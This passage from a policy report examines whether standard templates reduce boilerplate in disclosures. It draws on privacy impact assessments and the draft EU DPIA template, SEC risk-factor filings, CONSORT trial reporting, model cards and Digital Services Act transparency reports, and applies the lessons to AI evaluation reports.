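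Iwaya and colleagues also criticise some of the methods themselves. They write that a team using a "checklist approach" may tick off a list of a system's properties "without a real understanding of the risks", and they name the British and French methods as examples. However, they take this point from an earlier paper and do not measure it, and they add that people can misuse thorough methods too.

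These findings rest on limited evidence. By the reviewers' own scoring, only ten of the 28 qualitative studies adequately described how they collected their data, and only five described how they analysed it. Two of those five were by members of the review team. Only four studies used surveys, mostly of people who were convenient to reach. The best of the four reached 17 of the 27 national data protection authorities in the EU, but it mainly collected their opinions. The review also counts studies that mention a failure and does not measure how often assessments fail, so it cannot show whether one assessment in ten is perfunctory or nine in ten.

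The evidence on templates is even more limited. The review reports no controlled comparison of assessments written with and without a fixed form.

### One statute, two departments

Bamberger and Mulligan came closer than most to comparing agencies under the same rule. In the mid-2000s the US State Department and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) both planned to put radio-frequency identification chips, which a device can read without contact, into travel documents. The E-Government Act required both departments to carry out privacy impact assessments, and the two plans raised similar worries that somebody might read a chip without its holder's knowledge or use it to track the holder.

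The State Department wanted the chips in American passports. Its assessment was cursory and gave little attention to the chip's risks. DHS wanted them in the forms that foreign visitors carried across land borders, under its US-VISIT programme. Its assessment was much more thorough and set out how the system would work, where the privacy risks lay and how DHS meant to reduce them. For example, the chip would hold only a number, and the visitor's personal details would stay in a separate database.

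Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the difference to expertise, status and outside scrutiny. Congress had required DHS to appoint a senior privacy officer. That officer had enough standing that project managers could not easily ignore them, and had specialist staff, some of whom worked inside the programmes they assessed. The State Department had no privacy office of comparable weight. DHS also had an advisory committee of outside privacy experts, and Congress and campaign groups were watching it closely, so somebody was likely to notice an empty assessment.

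In a later chapter, which Iwaya and colleagues summarise, Bamberger and Mulligan explain why an agency without these pressures might do the minimum. A serious assessment disrupts established ways of working, and officials may see little to gain from using political capital on privacy when it competes with efficiency or national security. An agency required by an outside body to carry out assessments can adopt the procedure and look legitimate while barely changing its priorities.

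The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is too limited to establish it. It covers only two departments and one technology, and the departments differed in much besides their privacy offices. DHS was new, and its surveillance programmes were already controversial. With two cases, nobody can separate the effect of expertise from that of status or scrutiny. Iwaya and colleagues also judged the later chapter to be one of only three among the 28 qualitative studies that lacked a suitable design.

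Both departments worked from the same seven statutory topics, so the list alone cannot explain why one assessment was so much better than the other. A regulator who improved only the list's wording would have left the differences between the departments in place.

An agency's paperwork can be a misleading guide to how well it protects privacy. The State Department's assessment for the new passports was poor, but the department still made a substantial change to protect privacy because the public objected. When it proposed its passport rule in 2005, it received 2,335 comments, nearly all negative. It then added shielding to the cover and a feature that stops a device from reading the chip until it has scanned the printed page.

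### Who checks the answers?

Waldman makes the broadest case that companies' privacy work has become symbolic, using the theory of legal endogeneity described earlier. The evidence comes from interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and executives at firms that sell compliance software, and from product demonstrations, webinars, blogs and industry literature. Waldman finds that companies treat training courses, audits and paper trails as if they were privacy protection, and that software vendors offer to automate legal decisions.

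This is good evidence of how the compliance industry thinks and what it sells, but weaker evidence of what happens to people's data. A vendor that advertises an effortless paper trail believes customers want one, but some customers may buy the software to save time on routine records and spend that time on harder problems. Waldman accepts that many privacy professionals work hard to protect consumers, but argues that strong pressures work against them. The choice of interviewees probably affects the findings too. Bamberger and Mulligan's later research on companies drew on leading privacy officers, who are well placed to describe their own influence but may overrate it. Engineers may never see that influence. Waldman's argument also covers privacy law in general, including consent rules and settlements with the US Federal Trade Commission, so it bears on assessment forms only indirectly.

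Daniel Therrien, Canada's former privacy commissioner, complained that policies without enforcement become a check-box exercise. The British experience fits his complaint. Warren and colleagues found that organisations did not have to tell the regulator when they carried out an assessment, and that the regulator lacked the resources to validate the ones it knew about. An organisation therefore faced much the same consequences whether its answers were careful or empty.

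The GDPR introduced large fines but left organisations to assess their own risks. They commonly score a risk by multiplying its likelihood by its severity. Suppose a company rates each from 1 to 4 and treats a score of 9 or more as high. A risk rated 3 on both scores 9. If it still scores 9 after safeguards, the company must consult the regulator, which has eight weeks to reply and can take six more in a complex case. If the company rates the likelihood 2 instead, the score is 6 and the project can start at once. A team with a launch date therefore has a reason to choose the lower number, and can plausibly defend it because likelihood is often a guess.

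Regulators who read an assessment can look beyond its risk ratings. According to Rijo, FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low and still received a fine under Article 35. This case doesn't show how many similar assessments regulators have never read.

### The common EU template

Europe is now moving towards a single form. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, announced a draft template on 14 April 2026 in *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) and accepted public comments until 9 June. Once the text is final, according to the EDPB's consultation page, every national authority will take steps to adopt it, either as its only template or as a "meta-template" that its own form must be compatible with. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

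The template is voluntary, and Article 35 does not currently provide for one. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a proposed package of amendments to EU digital law, would change that. The EDPB would draft a common template and method, and the Commission would adopt them in binding form, according to the law firm Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*. EU legislators were still discussing the package in June 2026, according to Afep's *EDPB template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026).

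The draft, the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), mixes tick boxes with open questions. Three of its fields show how much depends on the details:

| Field in the draft | What could go wrong or right |
|---|---|
| For each item of personal data, justify the need for it, who receives it and how long the organisation keeps it | Long lists of data invite copied answers |
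| For each safeguard, discuss how well it works and tick "planned", "partially implemented" or "implemented" | An organisation can tick a box without attaching proof |
| State what the assessment covers, what it leaves out, and why | An organisation has to disclose its own gaps |

The first field is the most likely source of boilerplate. The European Banking Federation's *EBF response to the European Data Protection Board's consultation on its Template* (2026) warns that a literal reading could produce hundreds or thousands of entries. For a bank with 300 items of data, the table would need 900 justifications, and a neighbouring table on data quality would need another 300. Staff will write perhaps a dozen reasons and paste them across all 1,200 entries, so a reader will have a hard time finding the one unusual item.

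The tick boxes for safeguards are better than they look, because the EDPB has defined them. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) defines "implemented" to mean that the measure operates in the live system, "not just on paper", and that there is evidence it works. An organisation that ticks the box for an untested measure has therefore made a false statement rather than a vague one. But the table has no column for the evidence, so a reader has to trust the tick or ask for the evidence.

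The field on scope passes the test from the first section because two organisations with different gaps could not truthfully give the same answer. The banks want the EDPB to delete the part about what the assessment leaves out, arguing that its value is unclear and it may cause confusion. Of all the changes they request, this deletion would harm readers most.

Few of the groups that responded oppose a common template as such. Afep, which represents large French companies, warmly welcomes it. DOT Europe (2026) supports the change to Article 35, and Video Games Europe expects ready-made forms to ease the burden on organisations (*Public Consultation on the EDPB's DPIA template*, 2026). Supporters and critics disagree mainly about how detailed and how binding the form should be. IAB Europe (2026) considers the draft too complex for many organisations, especially smaller ones. The software industry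 group BSA warns against a "check-the-box approach", and the European Banking Federation fears a shift from assessing risk to "form-driven compliance". The federation also doubts that the template will stay voluntary in practice once every authority has aligned its own form with it.

These groups have an interest in lighter duties, as Google and Microsoft did in the dispute over the EU Code, and some of their proposals would do more to save work than to add information. For instance, the banks ask to replace answers with references to existing internal documents. This would cut duplication, but a reader without those documents would see only their titles. The groups' arithmetic about data items is still sound.

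CEDPO (2026), the European confederation of the data protection officers who would work with the template, supports it but thinks its value depends less on the form than on the quality of the analysis behind it. CEDPO wants the EDPB to state that assessments need people who understand the technology, security and business processes as well as the law, which is close to Bamberger and Mulligan's point about expertise. It also proposes a new field in which an organisation that decides not to follow its data protection officer's advice would have to record that decision and its reasons. This field would be hard to fill with standard text, because the answer depends on what the officer advised.

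### How far the comparison with AI holds

A privacy assessment is meant to change a project, so its success depends on whether it led a team to stop collecting people's locations, for example, and not on how polished the document is. An AI evaluation report is meant to inform people outside the company. If Larkfield ran excellent tests, delayed its model because of them, and then published one vague sentence, its customers might be safer but its readers would be no better informed. Evidence about whether privacy assessments change projects would therefore not show whether evaluation reports inform their readers.

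AI evaluation reports overlap with privacy impact assessments in the EU Code's Model Report, where a developer must justify its decision to accept a model's risks. This justification shares the assessments' weakness, because the company that wants to launch also decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Test results differ from a team's guess that a data leak is "unlikely" because an evaluator with access to the model can rerun a benchmark and get a different score. The record of privacy assessments is therefore probably a better guide to the justification than to the scores.

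The scarcity of published assessments further complicates the comparison. Iwaya and colleagues report that private companies publish almost none, and that government ones can be hard to find. Researchers who study published assessments may be looking at the better ones, since organisations have little reason to publish embarrassing ones. But Warren and colleagues warn that a final report often gives a misleading picture of the work behind it, which could be better or worse than the report suggests. Some organisations also keep assessments private because they expect staff to be less self-critical in a public document. Developers could make the same argument about model reports. The EU Code partly addresses this concern by having developers send the full report to the AI Office and publish only a summary, where necessary.

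AI regulators can scrutinise reports more easily than privacy regulators can. A national privacy authority cannot read every assessment in its country, and under the GDPR it normally sees one only if it asks or if the organisation reports a high remaining risk. The AI Office receives a Model Report for each of the most advanced models, which only a few companies build. If privacy assessments became perfunctory mainly because they got too little scrutiny, a regulator with enough expert staff could prevent the same result with evaluation reports, though scrutiny would help less if the main reason was that companies grade themselves.

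The existing studies can't settle which it was, and they are even weaker evidence about the effect of the template itself, because organisations that chose one also differed in their staff, their regulators and their reasons for writing an assessment. The new EU template could allow a better test if national authorities adopt it at different times. Researchers could then compare assessments of similar projects before and after each change, counting the project-specific statements in them and the design changes that followed. They would need access to the assessments, though, and the draft lets each organisation decide whether to publish. The d.pia.lab, a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, has asked the EDPB to encourage publication of the results and support public collections of them.

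## Why did company risk disclosures fill with boilerplate?

American public companies must publish their annual reports, whereas organisations publish few of their privacy assessments. Researchers can therefore run software over tens of thousands of annual reports and count how much text companies repeat or share. That amount rose for almost two decades, including in a section where the regulator had set no specific questions.

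### An open question inside a long form

American public companies file an annual report, Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets. The form is a template with fixed items in a fixed order, including a description of the business, management's discussion of the results, and the audited accounts. In Item 1A, a company describes its risk factors, the things that could make its shares a risky investment, but the SEC doesn't prescribe which risks it must discuss or at what length.

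Many companies wrote risk factors before they had to. Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, trace the practice to the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, whose "safe harbour" protects companies from some lawsuits over their forecasts. Suppose a company predicts sales of $500 million, achieves only $400 million, and its shareholders sue. If the company published "meaningful cautionary statements" alongside the forecast, a judge can often dismiss the claim early. In 2005 the SEC made risk factors compulsory in the annual reports of most public companies, and told companies to use plain English and avoid boilerplate.

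Paul Atkins, who supported that rule as a commissioner and now chairs the SEC, recalled in a February 2026 speech that the people who wrote it expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night" (Atkins, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*). *Limited Risk Disclosure Updates Despite Political and Economic Volatility* (Kingsley and Jaconi, 2026) reports that the average risk disclosure section among large companies is now 14.3 pages long.

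### How researchers count boilerplate

Accounting researchers usually measure the text that companies share with one another separately from "stickiness", the text that a company repeats from its previous year's report. In *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) measured both in 75,991 reports that 10,452 companies filed between 1996 and 2013.

| Measure | What the software counts | Median report | Change from 1996 to 2013 |
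|---|---|---|---|
| Length | All words | 37,370 words | From about 23,000 to almost 50,000 |
| Boilerplate | Words in sentences with a four-word phrase that is extremely common across companies that year | 29% of the text | Number of words tripled |
| Stickiness | Words in sentences with an eight-word phrase from the company's previous report | 67% of the text | Number of words tripled |
| Redundancy | Words in sentences that appear more than once in the same report | 6% of the text | From about 800 words to 3,300 |
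| Specificity | Named people, places and organisations, times and numbers | 51 per 1,000 words | Fell |
| Hard information | Numbers, leaving out dates and section numbers | 18 per 1,000 words | Fell |

Boilerplate grew by about 6% a year and total report length by about 4%, even after Dyer and colleagues adjusted for differences such as company size, debt and losses.

These measures are crude. A company might write, "The loss of our Ohio plant, which makes 60% of our valves, could have a material adverse effect on our business." If "a material adverse effect" is common enough to be on the software's list, the software counts all 21 words as boilerplate, even though they tell an investor something important. The specificity measure would pick up "Ohio" and "60%", which is one reason to use several measures together. Software can also miss empty text that is newly written. Dyer and colleagues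 acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether anyone found the text useful.

### Three topics out of 150

To find out what the extra text was about, Dyer and colleagues used Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a statistical method that groups words into topics when they tend to appear in the same documents. It might group "actuarial", "retirement" and "benefit", for example, and a researcher would label the group "pensions". The method also estimates how much of each report belongs to each topic, wherever in the report the text appears.

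The researchers have to choose the number of topics. Dyer and colleagues chose 150, partly on the basis of a test in which research assistants saw six words, five of them from the same topic, and had to pick out the one that didn't belong. The assistants agreed with the software more often when it used 150 topics than when it used 200 or 250.

Three of the 150 topics account for virtually all the growth in length: fair value and impairment (how a company estimates what its assets are worth and when it writes them down), internal controls (the checks that keep its accounts accurate), and risk factors. Each grew sharply in the year its new rule took effect, and all three had relatively high levels of boilerplate, stickiness and redundancy.

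Companies for which a rule mattered less also wrote more, and the added text was often especially heavy in boilerplate. They did this less with fair value, where they seem to have adjusted the text to how much the subject mattered to them. Templates for AI evaluations could have the same problem, because a developer with little to say in a compulsory field will probably fill it anyway. STREAM, the template for chemical and biological tests, avoids some of this by applying certain criteria only to the tests they suit.

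Dyer and colleagues describe trends and do not show that the rules caused worse reporting. In his published response, *Discussion of "The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, Miller (2017) warned against drawing strong conclusions from any one finding, because the study takes a high-level view. The timing is good evidence that new rules prompted companies to write more, but weaker evidence about quality. A company that had never discussed a risk and then wrote three dull pages about it would score worse on several measures while telling investors more.

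### The 2020 reform as an experiment

The SEC tried to make risk factors shorter and less generic in 2020. From 9 November of that year, new wording in Item 105, the rule behind the risk factor section, made three changes:

- companies had to disclose "material" risks, those a reasonable investor would consider important, where the old rule had called for the "most significant" ones;
- a company whose section ran to more than 15 pages had to add a summary of no more than two pages;
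- companies had to group risks under relevant headings, and put any generic ones at the end under the heading "General Risk Factors".

The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte and the University of Southern California have tracked the results in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The figures below combine their fourth review, *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* by Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi, with their fifth and latest, by Kingsley and Jaconi.

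| Reporting year | Average pages | Average number of risk factors |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 12.2 | Just under 31 |
| First | 13.3 | Just over 31 |
| Second | 13.6 | Just under 31.4 |
| Third | 13.6 | 31.5 |
| Fourth | 13.7 | 31.5 |
| Fifth | 14.3 | 32 |

The first five rows cover the same 434 companies and the last covers 427, so the change between the fourth and fifth years is partly due to the different sample. Even so, the sections are about two pages longer than they were before a reform that was meant to shorten them.

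The summary rule had some effect. Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi report in *SEC Risk Factor Disclosure Rules* that 32 companies cut their sections from more than 15 pages to 15 or fewer in the first year, and only one of the 32 included a summary. The SEC had predicted that some companies would shorten their sections. But the 32 were only 7% of the 439 companies reviewed, and 79% lengthened their sections. Page counts also don't show whether the 32 removed filler or information investors would have wanted.

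Most companies that had to write a summary copied all or most of the captions from the risk section, often word for word and in the same order. Only 21 ranked their risks by priority or listed fewer than half of them. About 22% of companies wrote a summary in the first year. These summaries averaged a page and a half, which added a third of a page per company across the whole sample.

Companies also used headings, but many were as broad as "business" or "operational". In the fifth year, 75 companies put between 20 and 54 risks under a single heading. Nearly a third used "General Risk Factors" every year, with about five risks under it. Kingsley and Jaconi describe this as contrary to the SEC's advice, but the SEC discouraged the generic risks, not the heading, which it prescribed for companies that included such risks anyway. The heading at least lets readers skip them. The other companies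 may have removed their generic risks or spread them among other headings.

The reform had no control group, because the new rule applied to all these companies at about the same time. It also took effect during the Covid-19 pandemic, which gave companies a new risk to describe. They later added others, and by the fourth year more than 60% of them mentioned AI, so some of the extra length reflects new dangers. The reviews count pages, headings and risks but don't measure specificity, so they show that the reform failed to shorten the sections but not whether the text became more or less generic.

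The latest review includes a better test of whether companies keep their risk factors current. Companies must report material changes in their risks every quarter. Kingsley and Jaconi looked at the first quarterly report each company filed after President Trump announced broad new tariffs on 2 April 2025. Of the 427 companies, 333 reported no changes. Most of the 94 that reported changes mentioned trade policy.

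Some of the 333 had good reasons not to update. Tariffs may not have affected them much, and a few had filed their annual reports so recently that they may already have covered the announcement. Others may have had wording broad enough to need no update. A company that warned in January that "changes in trade policy could harm our business" could leave the sentence alone in May because it was still true, but one that had named the countries it bought parts from and the tariffs it paid would have had to revise its text.

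### Copying during the pandemic

Covid-19 also made copying easier to see, because thousands of companies had to write about the same new risk within a few months. Stephen Choi, Mitu Gulati, Xuan Liu and Adam Pritchard studied pandemic disclosures in the annual and quarterly reports of about 3,000 companies from January 2020 to the end of 2023. According to *Boilerplate Risk Factors*, a post about the study by the law firm Allen Matkins, they found that companies played "follow the leader" by copying the first disclosures, which produced a considerable amount of boilerplate.

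Some of that similarity was reasonable. Lockdowns closed many businesses at once, and restaurants that could not serve customers would describe the problem in similar words. But a cruise line and a software company faced very different losses, and shared wording would have made it hard for an investor to tell how different they were.

Companies had also given little warning of a pandemic before COVID-19. Fewer than 21% of the annual reports filed in 2018 contained any pandemic-related terms, even though experts had listed pandemics among the major global risks for years. In *Management Disclosure of Risk Factors and COVID-19*, Loughran and McDonald (2023) found a weak positive correlation (0.137) between an industry's use of these terms and its share returns once the pandemic came. The correlation should have been negative if the most exposed companies had warned the most, but some of the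 worst-hit industries had barely mentioned the risk.

This finding bears on whether fixed risk categories can keep up with new AI capabilities. An open question lets a company report a danger that no regulator has thought of, but in 2018 most companies didn't use it to report even a widely known danger.

### Why judges and reviewers accept it

The law officially discourages boilerplate. The congressional report accompanying the safe harbour stated that "boilerplate warnings will not suffice". Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021) asked in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* why companies keep writing it, even though earlier research had linked it to costs such as more expensive capital. They looked at how judges and SEC staff treat risk factors in practice.

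A 2018 version of the paper covers more than 500 court opinions from 1996 to 2015 in which companies had asked a judge to dismiss a lawsuit over a forecast. In more than 80% of them, the judge ruled explicitly on whether the company's warnings were adequate. Judges were less likely to find the warnings inadequate when the text was longer and less specific. In a case against Motorola, the judge called the risk factors "extensive and specific, extending beyond eight pages". Another judge accepted a company's warnings because they were "virtually identical" to language that an appeals court had already approved.

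Vague text gives better protection because it covers more events. Suppose the company with the valve plant warns that a strike in Ohio could delay deliveries, and then a fire delays them. That warning doesn't cover the fire, but a warning that "events beyond our control could disrupt our operations" would cover the fire, the strike and almost anything else. When judges did find warnings inadequate, their most common reason was that the company had left out a material risk.

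SEC staff send a company a comment letter when they find its filing deficient. Cazier and colleagues found that companies whose risk factors closely resembled those of others in their industry were less likely to receive a letter about them. The reviewers specialise by industry, so they may treat the usual text as the standard. Companies can take advantage of this. A director at one of the four largest accounting firms told the researchers that the firm uses a database of risk factors and comment letters to help clients write their disclosures and estimate how likely they are to receive a letter.

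This closely matches the last step of Edelman's theory, in which officials accept what companies normally do as the meaning of the rule. However, the evidence is correlational. The court sample includes only companies that shareholders had sued, and companies with long, general warnings may differ from the others in ways that the controls for risk, industry, year and court circuit did not capture.

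Nelson and Pritchard complicate the case against lawsuits. They compared companies at high and low risk of a shareholder suit, using annual reports from 1996 to 2010. When risk factors were voluntary, companies at high risk wrote more of them, revised them more from year to year and used more readable language. Their risk factors also better predicted how volatile their shares would be. After the SEC made the section compulsory, companies at low risk wrote more, revised more and became more readable, which closed most of the gap. On these measures, both the threat of lawsuits and the mandate improved disclosure.

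The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Nelson and Pritchard measured word count, year-to-year changes and readability, but not whether the text named anything specific. Courts also treat these qualities differently. In a 2004 case against the healthcare company Baxter, an appeals court refused safe-harbour protection because the company's warnings had stayed the same while its risks changed. A company that wants this protection therefore has reason to write at length and revise every year, but also to keep the content general.

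Dyer and colleagues found that differences in litigation risk explained little of the growth in boilerplate over time. Lawsuits could still be a cause, because every company has had the same safe harbour since 1995, and a comparison between companies can easily miss an incentive they all share. One plausible reading is that the rules led companies to write more, while the safe harbour influenced how they wrote it. Nobody has tested this directly, since a test would require a group of companies that had to disclose their risks but could not use the disclosure in court.

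Weak enforcement is unlikely to be the main explanation. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) reports that the SEC brought 583 enforcement actions in the 2024 fiscal year, with $8.2 billion in financial remedies. These totals cover every kind of securities violation, and probably few of the cases concerned risk factors, but companies still have reason to fear the regulator. As described earlier, that fear can push lawyers towards vague wording.

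### What investors still learn

Investors do learn something from risk factors, despite the boilerplate. Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu found in 2016 that share prices reacted more strongly to specific risk factors than to general ones, and that analysts could assess a company's risks better when its disclosures were specific. Cazier and colleagues cite other research finding that risk factors help predict bad events at individual companies, but also a 2018 study in which the market's reaction to unexpected risk factors had weakened in recent years.

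Dyer and colleagues described an earlier version of their paper in a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *The Ever-Expanding 10-K*. They reported that, of the three topics behind the growth in 10-K length, only risk factors seemed to give the market new information. The text on fair value and internal controls did not, although companies wrote it under more detailed rules.

Even repeated text can be useful to a reader who has last year's report, because when most of a section stays the same, software can quickly find the one sentence that the company's lawyers decided to change. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen found that companies that changed the wording of their reports the most from one to the next went on to have lower share returns than companies that changed it the least. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Prices barely moved when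 the reports came out, which suggests that few investors had compared them with the previous ones.

Some omissions are much harder to detect. In the third review, Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi's *SEC Risk Factors Disclosure Analysis*, all 440 companies discussed cybersecurity risk. Of these, 179 stated that they had not had a material cybersecurity incident, and more than half did not disclose whether they had had one. A sentence such as "a breach could harm our reputation" doesn't show whether a breach has already happened. In 2021 the SEC took action against an education company that had described a data breach as a hypothetical risk after suffering one. A yes-or-no field would have forced the company to admit the breach or lie about it. The SEC moved closer to that approach in 2023 with a rule that companies must report a material incident within four days of deciding that it is material.

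### Open text and fixed fields

Companies wrote boilerplate risk factors in free-form text under a general principle, so their example doesn't prove that templates produce boilerplate. The SEC never gave companies a list of risks to address one by one, and Atkins argued in the same speech that long risk factors are "likely not the result of the SEC's rule". For AI evaluations, the closest equivalents are broad requests such as "describe the model's limitations" or California's requirement to summarize assessments of catastrophic risk. The history of risk factors is a stronger warning against these broad requests than against a field for the score after one, four and eight attempts.

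In the first-year review, Kingsley and colleagues found that most warnings about labour disputes had nearly interchangeable captions. But some companies added the percentage of staff covered by union contracts, when those contracts would expire, and any past strikes. Each of these details could be its own, narrower field, which a company could not truthfully fill in with another company's answer.

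Standardisation makes the financial statements in the same 10-K easy to compare across companies. If one company earns an operating profit of $30 million on sales of $200 million and another earns $90 million on sales of $1 billion, an investor can work out that the first keeps 15% of its sales as operating profit and the second 9%. Standard formats may also encourage companies to report more numbers. Dyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Elizabeth Blankespoor, who found that companies disclosed more quantitative information after the SEC required them to tag their figures so that computers could read them.

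Detailed rules did not prevent boilerplate in company disclosures on fair value and internal controls. A common layout is also not enough to make figures comparable. Investors can compare profit margins because accounting standards define sales and profit and auditors check the figures. AI developers have no equivalent rules for elicitation. If Larkfield and a competitor both entered 46% in the same field, one might have allowed eight attempts per question and the other only one.

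The SEC is considering how to reduce the boilerplate, and its chair has suggested two approaches. One is to move the generic text into a shared list of risks that affect nearly every company, such as natural disasters. Companies could refer to the list and add their own risks. The other is a new safe harbour, so that companies would not be liable for failing to mention widely publicised events likely to affect most companies, and would have less reason to write generic text.

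Investors disagree with parts of this plan. The California pension fund CalPERS agrees that boilerplate written out of fear of lawsuits doesn't serve investors, but it opposes replacing company-specific disclosures with a shared list, according to Hutchinson's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*. Its concern is reasonable, because a company could refer to the list and add nothing about its own exposure. The US Impact Investing Alliance told the SEC that companies should be more specific and that a narrower rule was the wrong solution. The SEC has yet to settle the matter. Its November 2026 proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform*, would simplify the rules on disclosing executive pay and leave Item 105 unchanged.

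## Have uniform templates improved reporting in other fields?

The history of free-text risk factors is only indirect evidence about uniform templates. Studies that compared what medical journals, social media platforms and AI developers published with the items on a shared checklist or template are more direct evidence. Medical trial reports were more complete in journals that had adopted a checklist. The newer European templates have made answers easier to check, but many answers are still vague, contradictory or missing.

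### A checklist for medical trials

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance and compare the results. Published reports often omit details that readers need to judge whether the comparison was fair. In the mid-1990s, trial researchers, statisticians and journal editors developed CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist of what such a report should contain. By 2012, more than 600 journals had endorsed it.

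*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. It mainly compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not. For each item, the table gives the share of trials in endorsing journals that reported it adequately, divided by the share in the other journals.

| Checklist item | Ratio | 99% confidence interval | Trials |
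|---|---|---|---|
| How the researchers hid upcoming treatment assignments from the staff enrolling patients | 1.81 | 1.25 to 2.61 | 2,396 |
| How they chose the number of patients | 1.61 | 1.13 to 2.29 | 1,843 |
| How they produced the random order | 1.59 | 1.38 to 1.84 | 2,231 |
| Scientific background | 1.07 | 1.01 to 1.14 | 513 |
| Details of the treatments | 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 638 |
| Which patients were eligible | 0.95 | 0.56 to 1.62 | 683 |

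If 30% of trials in the other journals explained how they hid the assignments, a ratio of 1.81 would mean about 54% did in the endorsing journals. That would be a large improvement, but nearly half of the trials would still omit the explanation. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27 measures in the review, although only five of the differences were statistically significant at the 1% level.

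The largest gains were in technical details that an author can easily forget. The checklist made no difference to how well authors described the treatments, probably because most would describe the drug they tested anyway. Elicitation in AI evaluations is more like the technical details, since a developer can report a score without describing the elicitation and the report will still seem complete.

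None of the evaluations assigned journals to CONSORT at random, and journals that endorse a checklist may also have stricter editors. Eleven evaluations avoided part of this problem by comparing the same journals before and after they endorsed CONSORT, but reporting may have been improving over time anyway. Four of the review's five authors had ties to CONSORT, three as its leaders. But a journal counted as an endorser even if it only recommended the checklist in its instructions to authors, so the review may understate what a strictly enforced checklist could do.

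Some journals go further and make authors submit a completed checklist, noting where in the paper each item appears. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) checked 12 randomly chosen trials from three such journals. Six of the trials needed a specialised version of the CONSORT checklist, but none had used it. For the other six, they compared the checklist with the published paper on six core items. Only one paper fully matched its checklist.

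In one of the mismatches, the authors claimed on the checklist that their paper explained how they kept assignments hidden. The paper said only that somebody had blindly picked a card for each participant, not who could have known the result or when. This is literal box-ticking, though the authors may have misunderstood the item. It also got past the editors and peer reviewers, who may have taken the completed checklist as reassurance. Twelve trials are too few to estimate how common the problem is.

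### Checklists and model cards in machine learning

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced a reproducibility checklist for submitted papers in 2019. Joelle Pineau and the programme's other organisers later reported that about three-quarters of that year's accepted papers linked to their code, up from about half the year before. The conference had also begun to encourage authors to share code, so the checklist may explain only part of the increase.

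Model cards date from the same period. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed them as short documents with standard headings, such as intended use and evaluation results. The cards spread widely on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, but developers could leave any heading empty or skip the card. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 cards from the site and found that only 44.2% of models had one. Developers filled in the section on training most often. They least often filled in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, which could put users off.

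*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a smaller and later study, found a similar gap in 100 Hugging Face model cards. More than 90% described the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but only about 60% named unsuitable uses, and about 20% discussed interpretability, meaning how far people can understand the model's inner workings. The high figure for evaluation metrics does not necessarily mean that developers had improved since the earlier study, because the two studies used different samples and categories.

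### Platform reports under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send a record of each content moderation decision, such as removing a post or suspending an account, to a public database and to publish periodic reports with totals. Platforms used to format their periodic reports in their own ways, and researchers could only check them against the database by hand. Since 1 July 2025, platforms have had to use official templates with common terms, codes and machine-readable files.

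Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports to use the new templates, which cover the second half of 2025. They compared the reports of eight large social media platforms with the European Commission's instructions and with the 630 million records the platforms had sent to the database for the same period. They found problems at all eight platforms after checking user numbers, how promptly the records arrived, the use of automation, the actions platforms took on their own initiative, and the actions they took after somebody reported content.

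| Platform | Days without sending records | Own-initiative actions in the database | Own-initiative actions in the report | Another problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 2 | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | Reported heavy automation but marked no record as fully automated |
| Instagram | 2 | 53.09 million | 55.92 million | Same as Facebook |
| LinkedIn | 0 | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | 24,570 actions after user notices in the database, 484 in the report |
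| Pinterest | 16 | 168.57 million | 184.34 million | Gave no accuracy figures by language |
| Snapchat | 0 | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | 1.76 million actions after user notices in the database, 2,961 in the report |
| TikTok | 36 | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | Used wrong codes for 7 of the 24 EU languages |
| X | 52 | None | 20.87 million | Labelled almost all its records "synthetic media" |
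| YouTube | 0 | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | Gave a link to a PDF instead of user numbers |

The own-initiative figures count actions against content that broke a platform's terms, and exclude YouTube's separate data on advertisements. The two columns should in principle match. They are within 10% of each other for Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, but YouTube's report contains more than 170 times as many actions as its database records do.

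Nobody outside the companies can tell which figure is right. A platform might have made a mistake, or it might count actions differently for the two purposes. If it left an action out of both figures, comparing them would not reveal the omission.

In an earlier version of the study, Trujillo and colleagues scored the platforms from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). X got 1.00 for its database records, while the others ranged from 3.43 for Pinterest to 4.29 for Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn. But X tied with Facebook and Instagram for the top score for reports, 4.67, and YouTube came last with 3.50. The revised version replaced the scores with three-level ratings and warned against reducing a platform's reporting to a single overall assessment. That warning is sensible because an average would hide the difference between X's reports and its records.

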